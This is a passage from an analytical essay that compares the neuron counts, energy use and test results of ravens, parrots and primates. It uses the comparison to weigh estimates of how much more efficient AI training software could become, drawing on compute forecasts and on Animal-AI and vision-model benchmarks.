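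The choice of test matters as much as its reliability. Great green macaws did better than African grey parrots on the cylinder task. Rössler and Auersperg describe another test of self-control, in which a disc slowly carries a better piece of food towards the bird while a worse piece is already within reach. The grey parrots waited up to 50 seconds, longer than the great green macaws and two other macaw species. Whichever of the two species has more neurons, the count can predict only one of these results. Evan MacLean makes a similar point about cats and dogs in Scientific American, where he argues that having more cortical neurons may not make one species "smarter", because cognition takes many forms and involves other parts of the brain.

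### Brains that belong to bodies

Barton and Barrett reject the question of how well neuron counts predict cognition. They argue that a brain can't be divided into a computer and its input and output devices, because thinking is bound up with how an animal senses and moves. In their view, researchers who count pallial neurons make this division by treating the pallium as an "onboard computer" that takes input from the senses and sends output to the muscles. If that were right, a crow and an ape could run much the same mental processes in different bodies, and the number of neurons would measure the power of each computer.

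Barton and Barrett's main anatomical example is vision in primates. The first visual area of a macaque's cortex is 51 percent of the size of a human's, but the later visual areas are 14 percent of the size of their human counterparts. These later areas, which differ most between the two species, are in regions that people often assume do the thinking. Brain scans show that these regions take part in attention, working memory and processing numbers as well as vision. Barton and Barrett doubt that anyone can draw a boundary between seeing and thinking.

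They also give examples from behaviour. Three primate species responded to sleight-of-hand tricks differently, depending on how far each species can move the thumb against the fingers. Human infants who fail the A-not-B task can pass it if an experimenter puts weights on their arms or stands them up. If the task tested only whether a child has a stable idea of a hidden object, the weights should make no difference. The cats that did well with wide tubes and worse with narrow ones fit the same pattern.

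Barton and Barrett compare the debate over neuron counts to arguing over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders best measures its design. Either may predict acceleration, but neither explains how the engine works, and both are less informative when the comparison includes aircraft engines. Barton and Barrett consider intelligence an even worse thing to try to predict than acceleration, because nobody can measure it directly and the usual definitions start from human abilities.

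These examples show that the body affects performance, but not that neuron count is unimportant. Engines with more cylinders tend to give more power, and innovative birds tend to have more pallial neurons. A limited version of the neuron-count hypothesis is compatible with much of what Barton and Barrett say. Among animals with similar bodies and brains, those with more neurons may usually be more flexible.

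The objection is stronger for comparisons between distant groups. The neurons that help a raven solve a puzzle may also guide its eyes, beak and wings, while many of a chimpanzee's neurons serve its hands. Nobody knows how to subtract the neurons needed for those other functions from either total. A raven has about a fifth or a sixth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee, but that ratio covers everything those neurons do, and the ratio for the puzzle alone could be larger or smaller.

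## Splitting the bird advantage into hardware and algorithm

If we assume that ravens and chimpanzees are equally able, and ignore the other work their neurons do, then the raven gets the same result from a much smaller brain. We can then calculate how much of its advantage comes from hardware and how much from a better algorithm.

### A raven and a chimpanzee

The size of the advantage depends on what we count. The table divides the chimpanzee's figure by the raven's for four quantities.

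| Quantity | Chimpanzee | Raven | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 449 g | 15 g | 30 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion | 2.2 billion | 13 |
| Pallial neurons | 6–7.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 5–6 |
| Power | 7.6 W | 0.19 W | 40 |

These ratios are rough. The chimpanzee's brain is only 25 times as large by volume, and about 27 times as heavy using Ruhr-Universität Bochum's figure of 400 grams, so 26-fold is a reasonable summary of the size difference. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 billion neurons for the chimpanzee's cortex, which would raise the pallial ratio to nearly 7.

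The chimpanzee's power is an estimate from its neuron count, but we can check it against glucose use per gram of brain. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a gram of human brain uses 0.31 micromoles of glucose per minute and a gram of baboon brain uses 0.44. If chimpanzee tissue falls between the two, a 449-gram brain uses 139 to 198 micromoles per minute, or 6.5 to 9.2 watts. That is about 34 to 49 times the raven's power. The ratio of 40 is within this range, so the chimpanzee estimate looks sound.

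The raven estimate is weaker because it assumes that raven neurons use as little energy as pigeon neurons. If they used as much as the average mammalian neuron, the ratio would fall from 40 to 13.

The chimpanzee's large cerebellum does not explain the difference in energy use. At Herculano-Houzel's average of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ micromoles per cortical neuron per minute, the chimpanzee's cortex alone would use 90 to 111 micromoles per minute. The raven's whole brain would use about 4.

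The ratio by mass hardly matters for AI, because a data centre doesn't have to fly with its hardware as a raven does with its brain. The energy ratio matters more, because electricity is a large cost of running AI, but it combines the effects of hardware and algorithm. To isolate the algorithm's effect, we need the ratio of operations, which nobody has measured in either animal. Neuron counts can replace it only if we know how many operations each neuron performs.

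### What small and cheap neurons save

The mass ratio of about 30 is the product of two factors. A milligram of raven brain contains about 145,000 neurons, 2.3 times as many as the 62,000 or so in a milligram of chimpanzee brain, and the chimpanzee has 13 times as many neurons in total. The energy ratio of about 40 splits in the same way. A mammalian neuron uses 3.1 times as much energy as a pigeon neuron, and the chimpanzee's 13 times as many neurons account for the rest.

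Bird brains save space by packing neurons densely, and they save energy because each neuron uses less. If each neuron does as much work as before, neither saving reduces the number of operations, so both are hardware gains. We shouldn't multiply them, because one is measured in grams and the other in joules.

The remaining factor of 13 shrinks to 5 or 6 if we count only pallial neurons, since ravens have about 55 percent of their neurons in the pallium and chimpanzees only 21 to 26 percent. The right figure depends on whether the chimpanzee's many cerebellar neurons help it solve the puzzles. If they don't, a raven that lacks them has not found a better way to solve puzzles, and we should use 5 or 6; otherwise the figure should be closer to 13.

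This leftover is algorithmic only if neurons in the two species do equal work. Let w be the number of operations that an average raven neuron performs for each one that an average chimpanzee neuron performs. Counting the whole brain,

algorithmic gain = 13 ÷ w

hardware gain = 3.1 × w

The two gains always multiply to about 40, whatever w is. The table shows three cases.

| Work per raven neuron, relative to a chimpanzee neuron | Hardware gain (operations per joule) | Algorithmic gain (ability per operation) |
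|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | 40 |
| Equal | 3 | 13 |
| 13 times | 40 | 1 |

The less work a bird's neurons do for the same behaviour, the better its algorithm must be. If von Eugen and colleagues are right that pigeon neurons save energy without signalling less, and this also holds for ravens, the saving comes from the hardware. If the neurons use less energy because they send fewer signals, the same measurement is evidence of a better algorithm. We can't tell from the pigeon scans which is true.

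Other evidence about w is thin. Synapse counts for zebra finch neurons are near the low end of the human range, which suggests that w could be less than 1. Crows' fast decisions might suggest a higher value. Nothing indicates that a bird neuron does at least five times as much work as a primate neuron, which would be needed to remove the leftover factor entirely. So if ravens equal chimpanzees, the ravens' algorithm is probably several times more efficient, and perhaps up to 40 times.

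Comparing a macaw with a squirrel monkey gives a different result. Scientific American reports that the macaw's 20-gram brain has about as many neurons as the monkey's 30-gram brain. People who rated the two animals' behaviour for AI Impacts saw no clear difference between them. Neuron density then explains the macaw's entire 1.5-fold advantage in mass, with nothing left to attribute to the algorithm unless the two animals' neurons do unequal amounts of work. The large part of the raven's advantage that density doesn't explain therefore depends on comparing the raven with a great ape.

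### The same calculation for monkeys and lemurs

We can test the assumption of equal ability on primates. Long-tailed macaques scored about as well as chimpanzees on most of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, though their brains are 64 cubic centimetres and chimpanzees' are 368.4. Scaling down from the rhesus macaque's 1.7 billion cortical neurons by the primate scaling rule, long-tailed macaques should have about 1.2 billion. That is a fifth or a sixth as many as a chimpanzee has, and about as many as a raven has.

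If similar scores meant equal ability, a macaque's algorithm would also be five or six times more efficient than a chimpanzee's. This is hard to believe, because the two lineages separated only 24 to 29 million years ago, according to Schmitt and colleagues, and both have the same kind of layered cortex. The extra tissue in a chimpanzee's brain also uses several watts. Natural selection would probably not maintain it if a brain a sixth of the size worked just as well.

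The extra neurons more likely do something the battery doesn't measure. Schmitt and colleagues warn that its tasks, designed to pick out human skills, may underestimate both what monkeys can do and how much species differ. The raven's leftover factor may then also be an artefact of the tests. Compared with the macaque instead of the chimpanzee, the raven has no clear advantage in pallial neurons. It still has an advantage in mass and energy, which neuron density and low energy use per neuron can account for.

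The problem is clearer with mouse lemurs. The rule for primates predicts about 0.2 billion neurons for their 1.6 cubic centimetre brains, around 140 times fewer than a chimpanzee has and 11 times fewer than a raven has. Since mouse lemurs did not differ significantly from chimpanzees in judging quantities, the same reasoning would make their algorithm 140 times better than a chimpanzee's. It would also make their algorithm much better than a raven's, even though lemurs have ordinary primate brains. Fichtel and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that lemurs are as able as larger-brained primates.

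Without the assumption of equal ability, we would need a unit of ability before we could divide by operations. Nobody has shown that ability is proportional to the odds of a correct answer, and an easier set of trials would change those odds without any change in the animals. In the study by Pika and colleagues, a chimpanzee's odds were 1.4 times a raven's on quantities and 4.5 times on space. If ability were proportional to odds, a raven would get about four times as much ability as a chimpanzee from each pallial neuron on quantities, but only slightly more on space.

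Fichtel and colleagues suggest a better test, in which each animal continues until it reaches a fixed standard, such as 80 percent correct. Researchers could then compare how many trials each species needs. This would distinguish animals that now tie because all of them pass or all of them guess. To estimate algorithmic efficiency from the result, researchers would still need to know how many operations each brain performed during those trials.

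### If layout matters little

Writers can draw opposite conclusions about AI from the same animals, partly because they disagree about the leftover factor. If ravens get more from each operation than apes do, some brains are far from the best possible design, but if the leftover factor is close to 1, birds and primates get about the same ability from the same number of neurons.

Scott Alexander thinks birds and primates are about equally intelligent per neuron. In a 2019 Slate Star Codex post, he concludes that the difference in organisation between the bird pallium and the mammalian cortex "doesn't matter much". Besides the AI Impacts survey, he cites lists of animals ranked by number of cortical neurons, which match most people's impressions of which animals are clever. He names the pilot whale as the main problem for this view, but the minke whale count has since made that exception doubtful.

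If abilities rise roughly in line with computing power, better hardware alone can produce more capable machines. Alexander says that computing power grows tenfold every 5 to 12 years, and that a giraffe has a tenth of a human's neurons. A machine that worked like an animal brain and had reached a giraffe's level would then reach the human level within 5 to 12 years, without a new algorithm. But Alexander says the forecast applies only to machines that work like animal brains, and the assumption that abilities rise in line with computing power again requires a unit of ability.

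Alexander also quotes a review by Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth that adds three factors to the neuron count: how densely the neurons are packed, how far apart they are, and how fast their fibres carry signals. All three are hardware properties. If short distances let a raven's neurons exchange more signals per second, w is greater than 1 and even less of the raven's advantage is algorithmic.

Alexander's argument is weakest where it generalizes from two successful layouts to layout in general. Researchers compare crows and parrots with primates because all of them are clever. Lineages whose circuits used their neurons poorly would attract less attention, so a sample of clever animals tends to make layout look unimportant. A billion neurons connected at random would presumably not produce a rook's behavior. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a six-layered cortex has no large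 advantage over the bird arrangement.

### Savings that evolution may have missed

On the optimistic reading, evolution missed large efficiency gains that engineers should be able to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give several reasons to think evolution searches inefficiently for intelligence. It selects for survival and reproduction, so much of the selection acts on other traits, such as defences against parasites. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Evolution can also get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve, whereas an engineer can notice the problem and start again.

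Mammals and birds separated over 300 million years ago, and no mammal measured so far has neurons that use as little energy as a pigeon's. If pigeon neurons do as much work as mammalian ones, evolution missed a threefold energy saving in an entire class of animals. This is the strongest support that birds give to the optimistic reading, but because the saving is in hardware, it suggests that better neurons may be possible rather than better algorithms.

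Even the hardware saving may have a drawback that glucose measurements don't capture. Thin fibres carry signals slowly, which matters little in a brain the size of a raven's but could matter in one the size of an elephant's. If so, the bird design would have suited only the smaller mammals and would not have been better for mammals in general.

An algorithmic gain in ravens would be more relevant, because it would show that the chimpanzee's brain wastes operations. It still wouldn't show that an AI system wastes them, since a language model might already avoid whatever makes the chimpanzee's brain inefficient.

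### A plateau or a shared inheritance

If birds and primates evolved differently arranged brains over 300 million years of separation and still ended up with about the same ability per neuron, perhaps both have reached a plateau and little improvement is possible. On this pessimistic reading, engineers would soon meet the same limit.

An example with invented figures shows how much this similarity is worth as evidence. Before looking at birds, suppose we give a 20 percent chance that clever animals are near the ceiling, meaning that no possible design gets much more ability from each operation. If they are near it, there is an 80 percent chance that two lineages will have similar ability per neuron. If they are far below it and free to find different designs, the chance is only 20 percent. The calculation then runs as follows:

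1. The chance that brains are near the ceiling and the lineages are similar is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
2. The chance that brains are far below the ceiling and the lineages are similar is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
3. Once we observe similarity, the chance that brains are near the ceiling is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16) = 50 percent.

On these assumptions, the bird evidence raises the probability of a plateau from 20 to 50 percent. But birds and primates both inherited vertebrate neurons, which limited the brain designs they could evolve. This shared limit could have kept both lineages at a similar efficiency, far below what other components would allow.

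Suppose there is a three in four chance that shared constraints work this way, and that they make similarity 80 percent likely even when brains are far below the ceiling. The overall chance of similarity when brains are far below the ceiling then rises from 0.2 to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The second line of the calculation becomes 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, and the chance of a plateau becomes 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.52), or about 24 percent, so similarity is now little evidence for a plateau.

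Crude tests weaken this evidence further. If animals with very different abilities often get similar scores, we should expect similar scores whether or not brains are near a ceiling. In the extreme case, where similar scores are equally likely either way, the probability stays at 20 percent.

A plateau in vertebrate brains would also not necessarily imply a ceiling on AI, because computers can copy a learned skill exactly or look up an item in a database, and brains can do neither.

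### How hard intelligence is to find

Repeated evolution is better evidence about how hard it is to find any design for intelligence, which is a separate question. Some writers argue that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom object that every intelligent species would find that it had evolved, even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers.

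Crows partly escape the bias because they are not our ancestors. A planet with observers must have had a line of increasingly intelligent animals leading to them, but it need not have a second intelligent lineage. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of their kind. Suppose we think it equally likely that crow-like intelligence appears outside the observers' own lineage on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers. Seeing crows on Earth then makes the 100 percent possibility 100 times as likely as the 1 percent possibility.

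Crows matter much less as evidence under a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption. Observers who follow it favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. There would be far more of them if intelligence evolves easily, so they would favour that hypothesis very strongly even without the evidence from crows. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from so little evidence.

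Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, Shulman and Bostrom point out several gaps in the evidence from repeated evolution:

- **Luck before the split.** Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited a nervous system from one early ancestor. Some obscure feature of that ancestor may have been very unlikely and also essential. Eyes are a precedent, since very different eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that were already present in a common ancestor.
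- **Designs that don't extend.** A crow's brain may use methods that cannot grow into human-level intelligence, as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being able to do much else.
- **The last stretch.** No second lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so crows reveal little about how hard it is to get from their abilities to ours. The lack of a second case is weak evidence of difficulty, though, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

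For the last stretch of evolution, Shulman and Bostrom argue from timing. They call a step hard if evolution would usually take longer to achieve it than a planet stays habitable. On planets where observers appear anyway, the hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time, just as burglars lucky enough to open several difficult locks within an hour tend to have spent similar times on each. A short period therefore has room for few hard steps, and the model implies that at most one happened in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

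Shulman and Bostrom's evidence counts against extreme difficulty in evolving the brains of crows and elephants from the first nervous systems. It supports the view that engineers can complete their search for an intelligent system, but it does not show how many operations that system will need.

The computation needed to find a design can differ enormously from the computation needed to run it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world contains about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take about 10³⁷ FLOP/s, assuming 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s depending on how each neuron is modeled. A raven's brain, one product of evolution's search, performs perhaps 10¹³ FLOP/s. If evolution had needed a thousand planets to find that brain, the search would have taken a thousand times as much computation,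 but the brain would still run on about 0.2 watts.

A design that many searchers find independently may even be inefficient. Beginners writing a program to search an alphabetical list are more likely to think of checking every entry than of repeatedly halving the list, though checking every entry can take 50,000 times as many comparisons for a million names.

Evolution puts some pressure on brains to use less energy, because an animal has to feed its brain. A design that evolved repeatedly in small animals can't have needed more energy than they could get from food. But we would know that even if ravens were the only clever birds that had ever evolved.

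## Estimates of how much more efficient AI software could become

Animal brains can serve as a starting point for estimating the limit of AI efficiency, though they can't show where it is. Davidson and colleagues started from humans rather than birds, and estimated in March 2025 that better software could raise AI's effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more. Forethought, the research group that published the estimate, called it a rough note and said it had less confidence than usual in the methods.

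### From a human lifetime to 12 orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give much of the working behind the estimate, which runs as follows:

1. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. This is its lifetime learning compute.
2. A future AI model, which Davidson and colleagues call GPT-6, takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train.
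3. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
4. Human learning is itself 4 to 10 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, because people learn from poor data and with an imperfect algorithm.
5. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

These 12 orders of magnitude describe how much more capable Davidson and Houlden think a system could become with the same training compute, measured by the extra compute that older methods would need to match it. Headroom, as defined earlier, is the compute that a better design would save at a fixed level of ability, and they think those savings could be much smaller. Taking 12 orders of magnitude off 10²⁹ FLOP leaves 10¹⁷, which a human brain performs in under two minutes, and it is hard to see how any design could learn a profession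 from so little computation. Clever birds are mainly evidence about savings at fixed ability, because they are supposed to do the same tasks as apes with less.

### What could improve on human learning

Davidson and Houlden build the 4 to 10 orders in step 4 from seven factors.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000× | A brain has far more synapses than experiences to train them on |
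| More relevant data | 3–10× | An expert spends at most a third of the day on focused study |
| Better data | 3–300× | Most teaching is far from the best possible |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3–100× | Signals travel slowly, and synapses adjust using only local information |
| Combining the best human traits | 3–10× | People differ widely in ability |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× | Evolution searches blindly and misses good designs |
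| Better coordination | 3–10× | People must cooperate through language |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and the high figures to about 9 × 10¹³, or 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extreme and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. They call the distance to the limit on efficiency a "massive remaining uncertainty".

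Experiments on AI models support their suspicion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the compute saved by several improvements to language models, separately and then together. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold, about a third smaller in orders of magnitude. The same proportional reduction would lower 14 orders of magnitude to about 9.4, close to Davidson and Houlden's upper limit. It would also lower their lower limit from 4 to about 2.7, but Davidson and Houlden left that figure unchanged.

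The largest factor, more data, depends on an analogy with language models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute when it learns from about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, for each parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one piece of data per second, or 10⁹ in 30 years. The same 20-to-1 ratio would call for 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data, two million times as many. A calculation by Tamay Besiroglu suggests that a system with the best balance of size and data could match such a brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

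Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance between size and training data may be completely different for a brain than for a language model. Ravens give a reason to think so. At one piece of data per second, a four-month-old raven has had about 10⁷ pieces, or one for every 400,000 of its estimated 4.2 × 10¹² synapses. A 30-year-old human has had one for every 100,000. By this measure the raven is even more "undertrained" than the human, yet it appears to have reached its full scores on the primate battery. Perhaps a second of seeing and moving provides far more training than one token does, or perhaps inborn structure supplies much of what a language model has to learn. Either possibility would weaken the analogy between brains and language models.

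### Training runs in 2026

The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP in step 2 was a projection. Davidson and colleagues assumed that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about a hundredfold per generation. GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which topped Epoch AI's index of capabilities in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. However, the number in a model's name no longer indicates how much compute was used to train it.

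Public estimates of the compute used to train the largest models are around a hundred times lower than 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, inferred from the company's overall supply of chips. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar figure by assuming that a 300-megawatt cluster performs 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed. Three months at 40 percent of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a run of 10²⁹ would be roughly three years away if growth continued at that rate.

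If AI training takes 10²⁷ rather than 10²⁹, the gap between AI training and human learning falls from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and the total falls from 12 to 10. Davidson and Houlden's own calculation uses 10²⁸ for a system that can fully automate AI research. They allow a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, which gives a total of 6 to 16.

The estimate depends surprisingly heavily on the size of the training run. If a company trained the same design first with 10²⁷ FLOP and then with 10²⁹, its software would not have become worse, yet this method would show two more orders of magnitude of room to improve. The whole gap reflects inefficiency only if the second model is still no more capable than a human. If the extra compute gives it abilities that people lack, part of the gap is due to those abilities. Davidson and colleagues also note that one of the model's operations may be more or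 less useful than one of the brain's.

### Four months of a raven's learning

The same method gives a raven's lifetime learning compute:

1. A raven's brain performs about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, scaling down from the human estimate by the number of neurons.
2. The ravens tested by Pika and colleagues had reached their full scores by four months of age, which is about 1.05 × 10⁷ seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives 2.6 × 10²⁰, or roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

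A raven's four-month total is about 3,600 times less than the human figure. The smaller brain accounts for a factor of 40 and the shorter time for a factor of 90, so the result depends more on the age at which we stop counting than on brain size. That age is uncertain because a change of experimenter may have hidden later improvement. If ravens took 16 months to reach their full ability, they would need about 10²¹ FLOP. A raven's FLOP/s is even less certain, and the lowest and highest estimates give four-month totals of about 10¹⁸ and 8 × 10²² FLOP.

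OpenAI used a similar amount of compute to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write plausible paragraphs but often lost track of the subject. Transformer reports that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's training a million times, so a single run took about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly four times the raven figure. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP takes about four million times as much compute as the raven figure, or 6.6 orders of magnitude more.

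That gap doesn't measure how much more efficient AI software could become, because AI models and ravens learn different things. For example, GPT-2 can write a paragraph, which no raven can do, but it couldn't find food under a cup as a raven can.

Much of an AI model's compute also goes into learning many languages and subjects. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes the text used to train GPT-2 as web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. A public version of that text contains about nine billion tokens. The largest models now learn from hundreds of trillions of tokens, in many languages and on subjects from law to programming. A smaller model could probably learn any one of these subjects with much less compute. But the raven's total also covers more than the test battery, since it includes learning to fly, feed itself and deal with other ravens.

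### Inborn structure as hidden training

A raven hatches with eyes, reflexes, curiosity, a forebrain divided into areas, and rules for how its synapses change. The figure of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP does not include the evolutionary search that produced all this.

A close parallel in AI is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. By the usual accounting, this is a gain of more than thirtyfold. If we also count the teacher's training, the first small model took 103 percent of the teacher's compute, so there was no saving. The compute per model falls as developers make more copies, just as the computation in evolution's search is spread across every raven.

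No one knows how much of evolution's computation to count as part of a raven's training. Shulman and Bostrom's central estimate for simulating the evolution of nervous systems is 10³⁷ FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, but that covers every animal that ever lived, not just the ancestors of ravens. Adding even a tiny share of it to the raven's total would give the raven more training compute than any AI system.

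The genome limits how much of this search an animal can inherit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human genome can hold at most about 10⁹ bits. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each would be nearer 6 × 10⁹, and bird genomes are smaller.) Storing the strengths of a raven's synapses at five bits each would take about 2 × 10¹³ bits, roughly 20,000 times their estimate, so the genome can't list them. But it can hold short instructions for building a brain that learns quickly. The design of an AI model is also short compared with its trained parameters, and researchers may run thousands of experiments to find a better design.

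AI models also benefit from earlier work that isn't counted in their training compute, including the experiments that led to their design and the thinking of the people who wrote their training text. A model that learns geometry from a textbook, for example, inherits centuries of work. A fair comparison would have to count what both the raven and the model inherit, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

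### Animal tests for AI agents

A shared set of tests would at least solve the problem of different tasks. The closest to this is Animal-AI, a virtual laboratory. *The Animal-AI Environment* introduced it in 2019 and presents animal tests as a way to measure many abilities in a single agent. The agent is a ball that moves around a square arena containing walls, ramps, tunnels and objects it can push. Green and yellow spheres stand in for food. Some walls are transparent, as in the cylinder task, and in some tests the reward rolls out of sight or the agent needs a tool to reach it.

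In 2019, more than 60 teams entered a competition to build agents for tests they had not seen. The organisers then released all 900 tests, in ten levels of increasing difficulty. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing, because even the best agents did much worse than a child on everything except finding food, judging quantities and one other category. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) added new tests in a later version, described in *The Animal-AI Environment*, and ran them on newer agents, including Dreamer-v3, which learns by trial and error.

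*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) also tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 40 of the tasks. The models were given a picture of the arena and replied with commands such as "go forward 10" or "turn 90 degrees". They passed some of the tasks in the two easiest levels but few of the harder ones. As a group, 59 children aged 6 to 10 did better on every level. None of the models beat the ten best agents from the competition on any level, and showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

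These results probably understate the models' understanding of the tasks. A model received a new picture only after finishing a series of movements, so if it turned all the way around, it could miss a reward beside it. It could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, while the children could adjust their movements at every moment. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model line up almost correctly with the reward and just miss it. The children could also learn from one task to the next, whereas the models started each task from scratch because keeping a longer record would have cost too much.

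Newer models still have trouble with some of the same skills. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested models on videos of a ball hidden under one of several cups, which resembles the cup-swapping task in the primate battery. When nobody moved the cups, most of the models were nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped sharply after one swap and fell to chance after a few more. Two versions of Gemini 3 failed even without swaps because they described swaps that had not happened. They answered almost perfectly when asked where the ball was at the start.

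In November 2026, *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* reported similar difficulties in simple mazes. Three models solved 6 of 150 mazes between them. Two newer frontier models solved 18 of 100 and handled long routes much better. Neither solved any maze that contained a switch, because they had trouble discovering what objects could do.

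A program written to track a cup through a video could do so with a modest number of operations per frame, so the models' failure does not show that the task needs more compute than they used in training. They fail because their training did not teach them this skill well. A raven's brain also uses more compute than the task needs. To measure efficiency with tests like these, researchers would need ravens' scores on the same tests. They would then have to train agents with increasing amounts of compute and record how much each needed to match those scores. Even then, the comparison would cover only a narrow set of skills.

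### How fast AI software has improved

Researchers disagree about how fast AI software has become more efficient, though this is easier to measure than how much more efficient it could become. The table compares five estimates of the past rate. Epoch AI reviewed earlier studies and tried to account for all stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running openly available models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from experiments on small models. Patel and Han trained small models with the methods and data of different years.

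| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 60× | Training compute needed to catch up with earlier models |
| Epoch AI | 10× (probably 2–50×) | Training, including later stages |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Running a trained model |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Training of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Training with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 |

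Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all of which imply that costs halve every six to eight months. Two of them concern training and one concerns running a model, so their agreement is coincidental and doesn't confirm any of them. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. The much-cited estimate of threefold a year assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower, a point Epoch AI concedes about its own researcher's work.

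Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from better algorithms depends heavily on scale. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to about 10²² FLOP, which was typical for training a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest runs. They estimate that, at that scale, all the improvements since 2012 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. In small training runs, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

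The extrapolation is long. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, while some of the projections reach 10²³. Patel and Han instead found that data mattered most, with better data giving a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 and better model designs only 3.7-fold. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because each study left out the other's main factor. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they did not measure the gain from switching to Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data.

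If data explains much of the progress, the gains may also be narrower than they look. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on the usual tests, but Llama 2 probably contains more information about old internet forums. Few people care about old forums, so the change is still an improvement. But training a model on more of what the tests measure does not necessarily make it more efficient at learning in general.

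Even if researchers agreed on the rate of improvement, it wouldn't show how much improvement is possible. Efficiency would take about 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude at threefold a year, and less than seven at 60-fold a year, but neither rate is evidence that a gain that large is possible. Someone searching an alphabetical list of a million names who switched from checking them one by one to repeatedly halving the list would record a 50,000-fold gain that year and none in any later year. Past gains do show the minimum by which older software could be improved. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the methods of 2012 could be made at least 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient at about 10²² FLOP. That figure doesn't apply to the methods of 2026, which already include those gains.

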